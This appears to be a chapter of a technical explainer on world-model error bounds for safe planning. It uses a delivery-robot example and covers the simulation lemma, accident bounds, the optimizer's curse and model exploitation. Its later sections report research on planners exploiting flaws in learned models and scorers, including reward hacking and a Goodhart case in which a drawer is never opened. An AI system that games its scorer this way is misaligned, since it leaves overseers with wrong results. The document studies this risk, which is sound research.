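More data won't help if the model lacks a variable it needs. Suppose the chance of a fall is 0.001 per step on a dry floor and 0.05 on a wet one, and the floor is wet one day in five. A model with no variable for wetness learns the average, 0.0108, and predicts a 10% risk for the ten steps of the short route. The real risk is 1% on dry days and 40% on wet ones, so the model overestimates the risk on dry days and underestimates it on wet ones, even though its average per step is correct. A variable can also go missing during operation.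 In a hypothetical case from *Towards Safe World Models*, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path, and notices the obstacle too late to stop.

Conditions can change after training. If the owner replaces the carpet on the landing with polished stone, the old logs are accurate only for the old floor. A frozen model will keep predicting the grip of carpet even if the robot slips repeatedly.

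The environment can also react to the agent's policy. During trials, people in the corridor may step aside for an unfamiliar robot. Once they learn that it always brakes for them, they may start to walk in front of it, and it will brake more often, including beside the stairwell. The probability of each next state then depends on the agent's policy as well as its current action. The trial data can't capture this, because people change their behavior only after they get used to the policy. The attackers that beat KataGo are an extreme case, since they learned their moves by playing against it.

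In principle, the state in a larger model could include what people have learned about the robot. The transition function would then be fixed again, but engineers would have to find a way to measure people's expectations.

### Do agents without an explicit model escape?

A model-free agent has no transition table that could be wrong. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently without building a model, by reacting to what it senses.

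Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that this is impossible for agents competent at a wide enough range of goals. The theorem covers agents that are given a goal and then act on it. A goal can have several stages, such as reaching one state and then another, and can offer alternatives. Its depth, n, is the largest number of stages in any alternative. For every goal up to this depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could achieve, so δ measures how far the agent may fall short.

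The theorem also requires that:

- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions;
- its transition probabilities don't change over time;
- every state can be reached from every other;
- the agent observes the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random.

Under these conditions, anyone who can see how the agent acts on different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

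|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof shows how to estimate, for example, the chance that the delivery robot succeeds when it tries to move east. The questioner gives the robot a choice of two goals: make 100 attempts and succeed at most k times, or make 100 attempts and succeed more than k times. Each goal requires a different first action, so the robot's first move reveals its choice. A perfectly competent robot picks the likelier goal. The questioner raises k until the choice switches. If the true probability is 0.6, this happens at k = 60.

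The guarantee is weakest for rare events, relative to their probability. With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.075 for a transition with probability 0.5. For a fall with probability 0.01, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet all the conditions and still have a model in which falls never happen. By the same formula, guaranteeing an error below 0.001 for the fall would require an agent competent at goals about 22,000 stages deep. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with a limited horizon or imperfect performance need not learn some low-probability transitions.

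The assumption that every state can be reached from every other also rules out permanent damage. For example, the theorem doesn't apply if a robot could fall down the stairs and never get back up. The theorem therefore doesn't cover many of the accidents that a safety specification is meant to limit.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved separately that the behaviour of such an agent, even a perfect one, gives no information about the transition probabilities. They tested the method on agents with longer goals in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered deeper goals.

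*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of the state, provided that δ is below one half. An agent with a δ of one half could toss a coin to choose between the two goals and reveal nothing. Oddly, an agent that sees only part of the state can achieve a goal without knowing it, because the goals refer to the true state. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

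The theorem proves that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also assumes that the agent is competent in the true environment over a wide range of goals. Success at one task is much weaker evidence that the information is present.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) shows that accurate prediction can be weak evidence that a model has learned the underlying laws. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different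 formulas, none of them close to Newton's law. When they used a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

The same researchers found something similar in networks that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. After further training to reconstruct the board, a network often produced a board that was wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Like a value-equivalent model, it had kept what its original task required and lost other details.

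These results don't contradict the theorem, since each network had learned only one task. An earlier experiment by Vafa and colleagues shows what can happen when the task changes slightly. They trained transformers on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, and one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips. But when they tried to draw the street maps implied by the transformers' directions, the maps contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have needed flyovers above other streets.

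The researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one to imitate detours. With no detours, the network trained on shortest routes produced a valid route on 99% of trips. This fell to 69% when 1% of turns were detours, and to 8% when 10% were. A network trained on random walks through the city still produced valid routes on 97% of trips when half of all turns were detours. Testing only on trips without detours would not have revealed this difference, because both networks had a 99% success rate on those trips.

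## How far can a plan's real result be from the predicted one?

The simulation lemma is a theorem that limits how far a plan's real result can be from the predicted one, given a known limit on the world model's error at each step. It goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). Kearns and Singh were studying how an agent can explore an unknown environment efficiently, and they needed to know how accurate an estimated model has to be for planning.

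### The simulation lemma

The lemma compares the value of one policy in the true environment with its value in the model. The two have the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Two numbers describe the model's error:

- e_R is the largest difference between the true reward and the model's reward, over all states and actions.
- e_T is the largest L1 error of the transition function. For one state and action, the L1 error is the sum, over all possible next states, of the differences between the true and the predicted probability. e_T is this sum for the worst state and action.

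Beside the stairwell, the delivery robot's model gives a 0.001 chance of a fall per step, but the real chance is 0.01. The model is off by 0.009 on the chance of a fall and by the same amount on the chance of no fall, so the L1 error is 0.018. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is always half the L1 error, so here it is 0.009.

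If V is the true value of the policy and V̂ is its value in the model, then in every state

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ e_R / (1−γ) + γ × e_T / (2(1−γ)²)

The proof takes a few lines. Let D be the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. A value is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, so the difference has at most three parts:

- The immediate rewards differ by at most e_R.
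- The model averages over the next states with the wrong probabilities. It shifts at most e_T/2 of the probability from some states to others, and no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1−γ). This part is therefore at most γ × e_T / (2(1−γ)).
- The model uses V̂ for the next state instead of V, which adds at most γD.

Together, D ≤ e_R + γ × e_T / (2(1−γ)) + γD. Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma.

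The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears squared in the transition term. With γ = 0.99, about 100 steps matter, and the model can be wrong about the next state at each of them. Each mistake can lose the agent all the reward it would have received afterwards, which is again up to 100. An error in a predicted reward affects only that reward, so the lemma multiplies e_R by 100 rather than 10,000. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the reward term 10 times larger and the transition term about 100 times larger. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this squared growth as the reason some researchers use a learned model only for rollouts of fewer than 10 steps.

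Kearns and Singh originally limited the error in each probability, and later authors replaced this with a limit on the sum of the absolute errors, called the L1 error. The sum can be much larger than any single error when there are many possible next states. If each of 1,000 probabilities is off by only 0.0001, the L1 error is 0.1.

### A tighter bound

If γ is 0.99, the model's rewards are exact and e_T is 0.02, the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step. The lemma then bounds the value error at 0.99 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.01²) = 99. The value lies between 0 and 100, so the error can't exceed 100 anyway, and the bound rules out almost nothing. If e_T is 0.04, the bound is 198, which is above that maximum.

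Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the problem to the standard proof, which adds another e_T/2 to the misplaced share of the probability at every step, even when no correctly placed probability is left. In the example, the misplaced share would reach 100% after 100 steps and an impossible 200% after 200.

Their own proof instead tracks the overlap between the two distributions. The overlap is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance. One can picture two copies of the robot, one in the building and one in the model, with their random outcomes linked so that they do the same thing as often as possible. At each step they stay together with probability at least 1 − e_T/2, so after t steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − e_T/2)ᵗ. The proof assumes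 the worst case once they separate.

While the copies are together, their rewards differ by at most e_R, and afterwards by at most 1. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − e_R)(1 − e_T/2)ᵗ. Adding this up over all steps, with the discount, gives

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1 − e_R) / (1 − γ(1 − e_T/2))

In the example, the new bound is 100 − 50.3, or about 49.7, which is half the older bound. It rises to 66.4 when e_T is 0.04. The two bounds almost agree for very accurate models. When e_T is 0.0002, the old bound is 0.99 and the new one is 0.98.

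Nobody can tighten the new bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it exactly. The case compares two processes. In the first, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The second is the same, except that at each step the agent has a probability of e_T/2 of entering a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. With the numbers above, the first process has a value of 100 and the second has a value of 50.3.

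The bound is the same whichever of the two processes is the model. If the model is the one without the drop, it omits a small risk of an irreversible accident. The theorem's worst case can therefore arise in ordinary situations, such as when a robot could fall down the stairs and be unable to get back up.

### The loss from planning in the wrong model

So far the policy has been fixed, but a planner compares many policies and picks the one with the highest value in the model. That policy may not be the best one in the environment, but its value there is below the best policy's by at most twice the value error.

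Suppose the model's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most 5, and the best policy is really worth 65. The model's estimate for that policy is then at least 60. The planner will choose a different policy only if its estimate is also at least 60, so that policy is really worth at least 55. The loss is therefore at most 10, twice the maximum error. In the example with an e_T of 0.02, the error bound is 49.7, and twice that is nearly the whole range of possible values.

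A loss this large requires the model to undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one. Ariq and Ahmad point out in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) that the loss depends on the difference between the two errors, so a model that undervalues both policies by 5 still ranks them correctly. They tested learned models on two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure, with 45 trained policies for each. The models ranked the policies close to their true order, with a Kendall's τ (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse) of 0.96 for the cheetah and 0.80 for the walker. For pairs of policies from the same training run, the error in the predicted difference was 67% of the maximum that the two separate errors would allow in the cheetah task, but only 11% in the walker task.

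Twice the prediction error can overestimate how much reward a planner gives up, because errors shared by all plans cancel when the planner compares them. These errors don't cancel when a plan's risk is compared with a fixed safety limit. If a model underestimates the risk of a fall by 5 percentage points on every route, it ranks the routes correctly, but even the safest one can exceed a 2% limit.

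### The probability of an accident

A bound on value doesn't settle whether the robot falls on fewer than 2% of its trips, but the picture of the two copies does lead to a bound on accidents. Suppose the total variation distance between the model and the environment is at most e at every step. After n steps, the two copies have identical histories with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. If the histories are identical, then a fall, a collision or any other event in those n steps has happened to both copies or to neither. The probability of the event in the environment therefore differs from its probability in the model by at most

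1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The bound contains no rewards or discount factor. It holds for every event that the model's states record, including events an engineer thinks of only after training.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved the bound for Markov chains, which have no choice of action. A Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain once the policy is fixed. Bian and Abate also showed that the bound is exact in some cases. In their example, one state never leads to a particular outcome and another leads to it with probability e at each step, so the chances of reaching that outcome within n steps are 0 and 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

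For the delivery robot on the short route, e is 0.009 and n is 10, so the true risk can be up to 8.6 percentage points higher than the model's figure. Adding this to the claimed 1.0% gives a bound of 9.6%, which matches the true risk to one decimal place. The bound is so close because the model's only error is that it assigns too little probability to falling.

The owner's limit of 2% is one percentage point above the claimed risk, so for the claim to be safe, e can be at most about 0.001. The model's error per step therefore has to be about as small as the risk per step in the claim, which is one in a thousand.

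Longer plans need a much more accurate model. The table shows how far the probability of an event can be from the model's figure, in percentage points:

| Model error per step (e) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6 | 63.4 | almost 100 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 63.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Researchers often use a simpler limit. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses n × e, or 1 if that is smaller, as the limit on the difference. For short plans the two limits are nearly the same. For the delivery robot, the simpler one is 9.0 percentage points instead of 8.6. For 1,000 steps with an e of 0.001, the simpler limit is 100 points, which is the largest difference possible.

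Dalrymple and colleagues give a closely related rule in a footnote to their paper on guaranteed safe AI. Their e bounds the probability that the model is wrong at a given step, not a distance between distributions. If there is reason to believe that this bound holds at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. They offer this as a very simple example of how a verifier can account for doubts about the model.

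With an e of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the rule gives 37%. A robot that takes one step per second would reach 1,000 steps in about 17 minutes. The real figure may be far higher, since many wrong predictions are harmless, but the rule guarantees only the 37% minimum. Guaranteeing 99% over the same 1,000 steps would require an e of about 0.00001.

The bound works best when both processes are known. Bian and Abate tried it on an invented weather model for a holiday resort, in which humidity can take any value between 0 and 1. They simplified the model by dividing humidity into 1,000 bands, and calculated a 0.3654 probability of two rainy days in a row within the next three days, with a guaranteed margin of error of 0.003. The exact probability in the original model is 0.3658.

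They could prove a limit on e because they had written the equations for both models themselves. When a robot operates in a building, nobody has the building's equations, so someone has to measure e.

The same paper shows a risk of simplifying a model by merging similar states. For example, a landing might have 101 spots, with the chance of a fall rising by one percentage point from each spot to the next, from 0% at the first to 100% at the last. Neighbouring spots are almost the same, but if an engineer merges neighbours all the way along, a harmless spot and a certain fall end up in one group. Bian and Abate used a chain of this kind to argue against a looser definition of similarity from earlier papers that Abate wrote or co-wrote. Under that definition, predictions only two steps ahead can be completely wrong, however small the permitted error per step.

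### Distances instead of probabilities

Total variation distance can be too strict when states are continuous. Suppose a model predicts that a robot will stop exactly 1.000 metres from a wall, and the robot actually stops at 1.001 metres. The two outcomes are different states, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and the bound allows any result.

A large e therefore doesn't prove that a plan is dangerous. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A model that ignores the static can't predict what the camera will see, but it can still predict the value of every policy exactly. For continuous states, they recommend measures that account for how far apart two states are.

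*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a simulation lemma based on such distances, for environments without randomness. Each step adds a new prediction error and can also stretch the gap that already exists between the predicted and the real position. The lemma limits the stretching to a factor of

K = L_f × (1 + L_π)

L_f is the largest factor by which one step can increase the difference between two situations. L_π measures how much the policy's actions change when the state changes slightly. The lemma requires γK to be less than 1. With γ = 0.99, K has to be below about 1.01, so the lemma applies only if gaps hardly grow.

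This condition may be realistic on a flat corridor floor. But at the top of the stairs, two robots can start a millimetre apart and one can stay on the landing while the other drops three metres, so the gap between them grows by a factor of 3,000. Since L_f is a worst case over all situations, a single such edge breaks the condition for the whole building. A bound of this kind is easiest to obtain where small differences have small consequences, which is not the case near many hazards.

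### Worst-case error and average error

The accident bound, in the form used so far, requires the model's error to be small at every state and action the policy reaches. Training does not ensure this, because it reduces the average error over past data. Luo and colleagues remark that it is hard to keep the largest error small, or even to assess it, in practice.

Suppose the delivery robot's logs contain 100,000 steps, of which 100 were beside the stairwell. The model is off by 0.009 at those 100 steps and exact everywhere else. Its average error over the logs is 0.000009, less than a hundredth of the 0.001 that the 2% limit allows. But every step of the short route is beside the stairwell, so the model is off by 0.009 at every step a robot takes on that route.

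Dann and colleagues relate the two figures with a coverage constant, κ, which is the largest ratio of how often a policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. The average error along the policy is at most κ times the average error in the data. All of the short route's steps are beside the stairwell, compared with only 0.1% of the logged steps, so κ is 1,000 and the bound is 1,000 × 0.000009, which is again 0.009. If the logs contained no steps beside the stairwell, no finite κ would exist and, as Dann and colleagues note, the guarantee would be void.

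Luo and colleagues also present a version of the simulation lemma that starts from the average error in the data. It needs a second term for the difference between the new policy and the policy that collected the data:

2√2 × √e_π / (1−γ)²

Rewards here are again at most 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and e_π is its largest value in any state between the two policies' choices. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one always takes the first. Then e_π is 0.69, and with γ = 0.99 the term comes to more than 23,000, even though the value itself can't exceed 100. The term stays this large even if the model fits the data perfectly. To bring it below 100, the two policies would have to make the same choice at least 399 times out of 400. A planner that improves on the old behaviour will usually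 differ from it much more than that.

A more useful bound counts the error only where the policy actually goes. Write e(s, a) for the total variation distance at one state and action. Now replace the environment with the model one step at a time, starting from the last step. Each replacement changes the probability of an accident by at most the average error at the state and action that the robot has reached by then. After n replacements, the whole plan runs in the model, so the two probabilities differ by at most

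E[ e(s₀, a₀) + e(s₁, a₁) + … + e(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) ]

where E is the average over trips in the true environment. On the short route, the robot takes 9.56 steps beside the stairwell on average, because some trips end early in a fall. Multiplied by 0.009, this again gives 8.6 percentage points. On the long route, it takes no such steps, and the model's mistake about the stairwell contributes nothing. The same faulty model can therefore support a sound safety claim about one route and not about the other.

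For values, there is an exact equation in place of a bound. Ariq and Ahmad write the true value of a policy minus its value in the model as

1/(1−γ) × E[ r − r̂ + γ × (P − P̂)V̂ ]

The average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the true environment, and the discount gives earlier visits more weight. The term r − r̂ is the error in the reward, and (P − P̂)V̂ is the error in the average value of the next state. Jamieson teaches an equivalent equation in matrix form in a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning. Because the equation keeps the sign of each error, overestimates and underestimates can cancel. A wrong prediction of the next state also adds nothing to the gap between the predicted and real results if the model gives the predicted and actual states the same value.

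These formulas are hard to use because nobody knows which states the policy will visit in the true environment until it has run there. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) gives a bound on the loss from planning that instead averages over the states the model predicts the policy will visit. An engineer can compute these predicted visits in advance, but still has to find out how wrong the model is at each state.

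Rigter and colleagues prove a bound that adds two such averages, one along the policy the planner chose and one along the policy that is actually best. A safety claim about the chosen plan depends only on the model's error along that plan, but a claim that no better plan exists also depends on the error along the best plan, which the planner may have rejected because of that error.

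## Why does a planner tend to pick the plans its model is wrong about?

A world model is usually more wrong about the plan a planner chooses than about a plan picked at random. The planner chooses the plan with the best predicted result, which favours both good plans and plans whose results the model overestimates.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the delivery robot's planner compares several plans that are all worth exactly 50. The model's prediction for each is off by a random amount, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Each prediction is right on average, but the highest of them is usually too high:

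| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking plan, in standard deviations | Its average predicted value | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 54.2 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7 | 50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 66.2 | 50 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The effect doesn't require normally distributed errors. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) notes that if someone picks the decision with the lowest average cost in a data set, that average tends to understate the decision's true cost.

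More search makes the overestimate larger, because comparing more plans doesn't improve the model. If the errors are normally distributed, the growth is slow: going from 100 plans to 1,000 adds only about 0.7 standard deviations. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the model is exact for 999 plans in 1,000 and overrates the other by 50, because its floor plan leaves out a stairwell and so it predicts that the robot can drive straight across. The average error over all plans is only 0.05, but the planner picks an overrated plan once it finds one. A set of 10 random plans has a 1% chance of including one. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 9,000, the number of predictions that Gao and colleagues' planner made for each plan, it is 99.99%.

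In these examples, the planner loses no reward by choosing an overrated plan, unless the robot falls down the missing stairwell. It can lose reward when the model predicts some plans more accurately than others. Suppose ten familiar routes are each worth 50, with a standard deviation of 1 in the predictions, and ten unfamiliar routes are each worth 45, with a standard deviation of 10. The highest prediction averages 51.5 among the familiar routes and 60.4 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will choose an unfamiliar route about 95% of the time and lose 5 each time it does.

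The curse is weaker when the plans' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their 2006 paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and it is the best one 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The 2006 paper had reported the 0.54 figure as 0.22 because of a mistake in its simulation.

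Errors that plans share also matter less. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of 0.75, every overestimate in the table falls by half. Choosing among a thousand slight variations on one route therefore carries less risk of overestimation than choosing among a thousand unrelated routes.

### Planner overfitting

Reinforcement learning researchers found the same problem in learned models. A few described controllers as "exploiting" a model's uncertainty as early as the 1990s. "Model exploitation" means choosing a plan because the model overestimates how well it will work. The term became common after a 2018 paper on recurrent world models by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber and a 2019 paper by Michael Janner and colleagues.

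*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) compares this tendency to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible formula fits the noise in a small data set and then predicts new data badly. A planner that can choose from many policies can likewise fit its policy to the model's mistakes.

They prove a bound that shows the trade-off. Suppose the planner may choose only from a restricted set of policies. Its loss, compared with the best policy of all, is at most the sum of two terms:

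- the loss from the restriction itself, which is the gap between the best policy of all and the best one in the set;
- twice the largest error in the model's value for any policy in the set.

Adding policies to the set never increases the first term or decreases the second. For a model estimated from samples, a further bound on the second term grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies. When errors are normally distributed, the optimizer's curse grows at roughly the same slow rate.

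A planner can restrict the set of policies it chooses from by planning with a lower discount factor than the true one. At a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts, so if the planner knows the rewards, the same policy is best whatever the transition function. With a higher discount factor, the best policy depends on the transition function, so mistakes in the model can affect the choice. An environment with 10 states and 2 actions has up to 1,024 policies to choose from.

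Arumugam and colleagues tested this in random environments of that size, repeating an experiment Nan Jiang and colleagues published in 2015. They estimated each model from 5 to 50 short runs of a random policy, planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and evaluated the resulting plans with the true factor of 0.99. Intermediate factors worked best, and the best factor rose as the models got more data. Restricting the planner to policies that sometimes act at random had nearly the same effect, since such policies are harder to tailor to a model's errors.

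These methods make the planner worse at optimising in its model so that it does better in the environment. They don't make it cautious. For example, a robot that plans only a few steps ahead has less opportunity to exploit errors in its model, but it may also fail to predict that its path leads to a stairwell.

### When two models rank policies differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of exploitation in terms of rankings. Write V for a policy's value in the true environment and V̂ for its value in the model. The pair is exploitable, for a given reward and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

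V(π) > V(π′) but V̂(π′) > V̂(π)

The delivery robot meets this definition if a delivery earns a reward of 1, a fall earns −1 and γ is 0.99. In the model, the short route has a value of 0.89 and the 30-step route has a value of 0.75. In the building, the short route has a value of 0.73 and the 30-step route has the same value as in the model, so the 30-step route is better.

The main theorem states that such a reversal must exist under these conditions:

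- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and every state is reachable.
- The set of policies contains at least one that gives every action some probability in every state, together with all policies sufficiently close to it.
- In the environment and in the model, some policies have different values.
- The environment and the model do not rank all the policies in exactly the same order.

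The proof treats a policy as a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. At any policy, one direction of change raises V fastest and one raises V̂ fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises one value while lowering the other, so the policies before and after that change are a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the environment and the model rank all policies alike, which the last condition excludes.

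The theorem assumes that the two rankings are not identical. This already means that for some pair of policies, either the order is reversed or one ranking has a tie where the other has a difference. The theorem adds that the disagreements cannot all be ties. This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because a model can be wrong and still rank policies correctly. The paper gives a three-state example in which the model misplaces up to 14% of the probability and still ranks a whole family of policies correctly.

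The theorem also holds for the set of policies whose reward is within any fixed distance of the best, however small, so reversals aren't limited to bad policies that no planner would choose. But if "best" means best in the true environment, two policies within 0.01 of the best can't differ by more than 0.01 there, so a reversal between them has little effect on reward. The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but not that the reversal is large or that the planner will choose the worse policy.

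It also doesn't cover a short list of candidates, such as two routes. The paper shows that for some finite sets of policies, no two models rank the policies differently without reversing any pair. In its example, one policy earns 1 at every step whatever the transition function, a second always earns 0, and a third earns something in between. The example is reassuring for a planner, though, because no model can get that order wrong.

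The same theorem covers reward hacking, which Joar Skalse and colleagues defined in 2022. In reward hacking, the transition function is fixed and two reward functions rank two policies in opposite orders. For finite sets of policies, a reward function nearly always has a substitute that ranks some policies differently but never reverses the order of any two. The example with three policies shows that this is not guaranteed for transition functions.

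### How large can a reversal be?

A second theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* limits the size of reversals. It uses the tighter version of the simulation lemma that Lobel and Parr proved. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model and the environment for any state and action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. A reversal larger than ε, meaning one in which both differences in value exceed ε, is impossible if the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

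H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For the delivery robot's δ of 0.009 and an ε of 1, H is about 11.5, so the theorem rules out reversals larger than 1 only if the discount factor γ is at most about 0.91. With γ = 0.99, it rules out only reversals larger than 47, on a scale from 0 to 100. To rule out reversals larger than 1 with γ = 0.99, the model's error would have to be about 0.0001.

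A small example proves that no general formula can do better. It turns the two processes from Lobel and Parr's worst case into two corridors, a safe one and one with a 1% chance per step of a fall that ends all reward. With γ = 0.99, the safe corridor is worth 100 and the dangerous one 50.3. The model mixes up the two corridors. This is an error of only 0.01 at each step, but it swaps their values, so the planner sends the robot down the dangerous corridor every time.

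Most models will not be wrong in such an unlucky way. The paper also reports two reversals found by searching random three-state environments with γ = 0.9. Their sizes were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem allowed up to 8.8 and 8.5, respectively. The model with the larger error per step had the smaller reversal, so per-step error alone is a poor guide to how badly a model will mislead a planner.

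### Harder search with a learned scorer

A planner also needs a way to score the outcomes it predicts. If it learns the scorer from data, it can exploit the scorer's mistakes in the same way. Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured this directly in *Goodhart in the Planner*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it.

Their main experiments study errors in the reward, not the dynamics. The planner predicted outcomes with the true simulator, so its dynamics model was exact. The reward came from a small neural network trained on comparisons between pairs of recorded movements.

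At each step, the planner took the actions suggested by a policy that imitates recorded behaviour and made 256 noisy variations of them, each 20 steps long. It scored the variations and executed the first action of a weighted average. In a gentle search, the weights were spread over many variations. In a hard search, the best-scoring ones got nearly all the weight. The table gives the average true return, which is the total reward over an episode:

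| Task and source of comparisons | Imitating policy alone | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah, 2,000 pairs from crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping robot, 2,000 pairs from crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic pairs | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 pairs judged by a person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
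| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic pairs | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With a learned scorer, harder search lowered the true return in all five cases. With the human comparisons, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the imitating policy opened it every time. The results with the perfect scorer show that search itself usually didn't cause the drop. But the hopping robot's return fell from 575 to 396 under harder search even with the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and didn't account for later falls.

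The usual test of a scorer is held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons set aside from training that it gets right, and this test did not reveal the problem. The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic pairs had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but Bakshi and Bose found a correlation of only 0.07 between its scores for the planner's own 256 proposals and the true returns. By contrast, the hopping robot's scorer had a correlation with the true reward of just 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

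The scorer trained on human comparisons had the highest held-out accuracy, 0.97, but led to the worst results. The person making the comparisons had been unable to decide 55 of the 300 pairs. When the researchers put only the decided pairs in their true order, hard search never opened the drawer. When they also put the undecided pairs in their true order, it opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. A planner mostly compares plans that differ slightly, so it needs a scorer that ranks similar plans correctly, and a test on clearly different recordings can miss errors in those rankings.

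In recordings of the runs with synthetic comparisons, the planner moved the arm into a corner that never appeared in the training data and that the scorer rated highly. In the runs with human comparisons, it made the arm do a pulling motion about 10 centimetres in front of the handle, without touching it.

Bakshi and Bose also prove a worst-case bound. If the planner picks the best-scoring of N plans, the true improvement over an average proposal can fall short of the estimated improvement by up to σ × √(N − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the proposals. For 256 plans this is about 16σ, compared with an average shortfall of about 2.8σ if the errors are normal and the plans are equally good. The worst case occurs when one proposal is badly overrated and all the others have the same error, as with the missing stairwell.

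The effect is not universal. In a task where the arm opens a window, harder search with a learned scorer raised the return to at least 375, from 295 without search. With 2,000 synthetic pairs instead of 500, harder search became safe in the drawer task, but not in the plate task. All the tasks are simulated, and only two people, the researchers themselves, made the human comparisons for the arm.

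Bakshi and Bose repeated two of the tasks with a learned dynamics model. Hard search with a perfect scorer still beat the imitating policy, by 688 to 412 for the cheetah and 1,013 to 898 for the drawer. So the errors in the learned dynamics lowered the return somewhat compared with the true simulator but didn't ruin the plans. Replacing the perfect scorer with the learned one lowered hard search's return much more, to 255 for the cheetah and 650 for the drawer in the same dynamics model.

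### Evidence of a less harmful kind

If planners exploit errors in their models, a planner that follows the model's gradients should be especially prone to doing so. A gradient shows which small change to a plan would raise its predicted return the most, and the planner will make that change whether or not the actual return would also rise.

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, tested such a planner on two simulated navigation tasks in which a robot has to reach a series of goals without touching hazards. An episode ends at the first contact. The world model was learned entirely from recorded data. Successive convexification improves a plan by repeatedly replacing the model with a simpler approximation around the current plan and solving the simpler problem. Younger's main planner applied this method to a plan found by a small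 random search. He compared it with two planners that use only random search, which drew 128 times as many samples in the main comparison.

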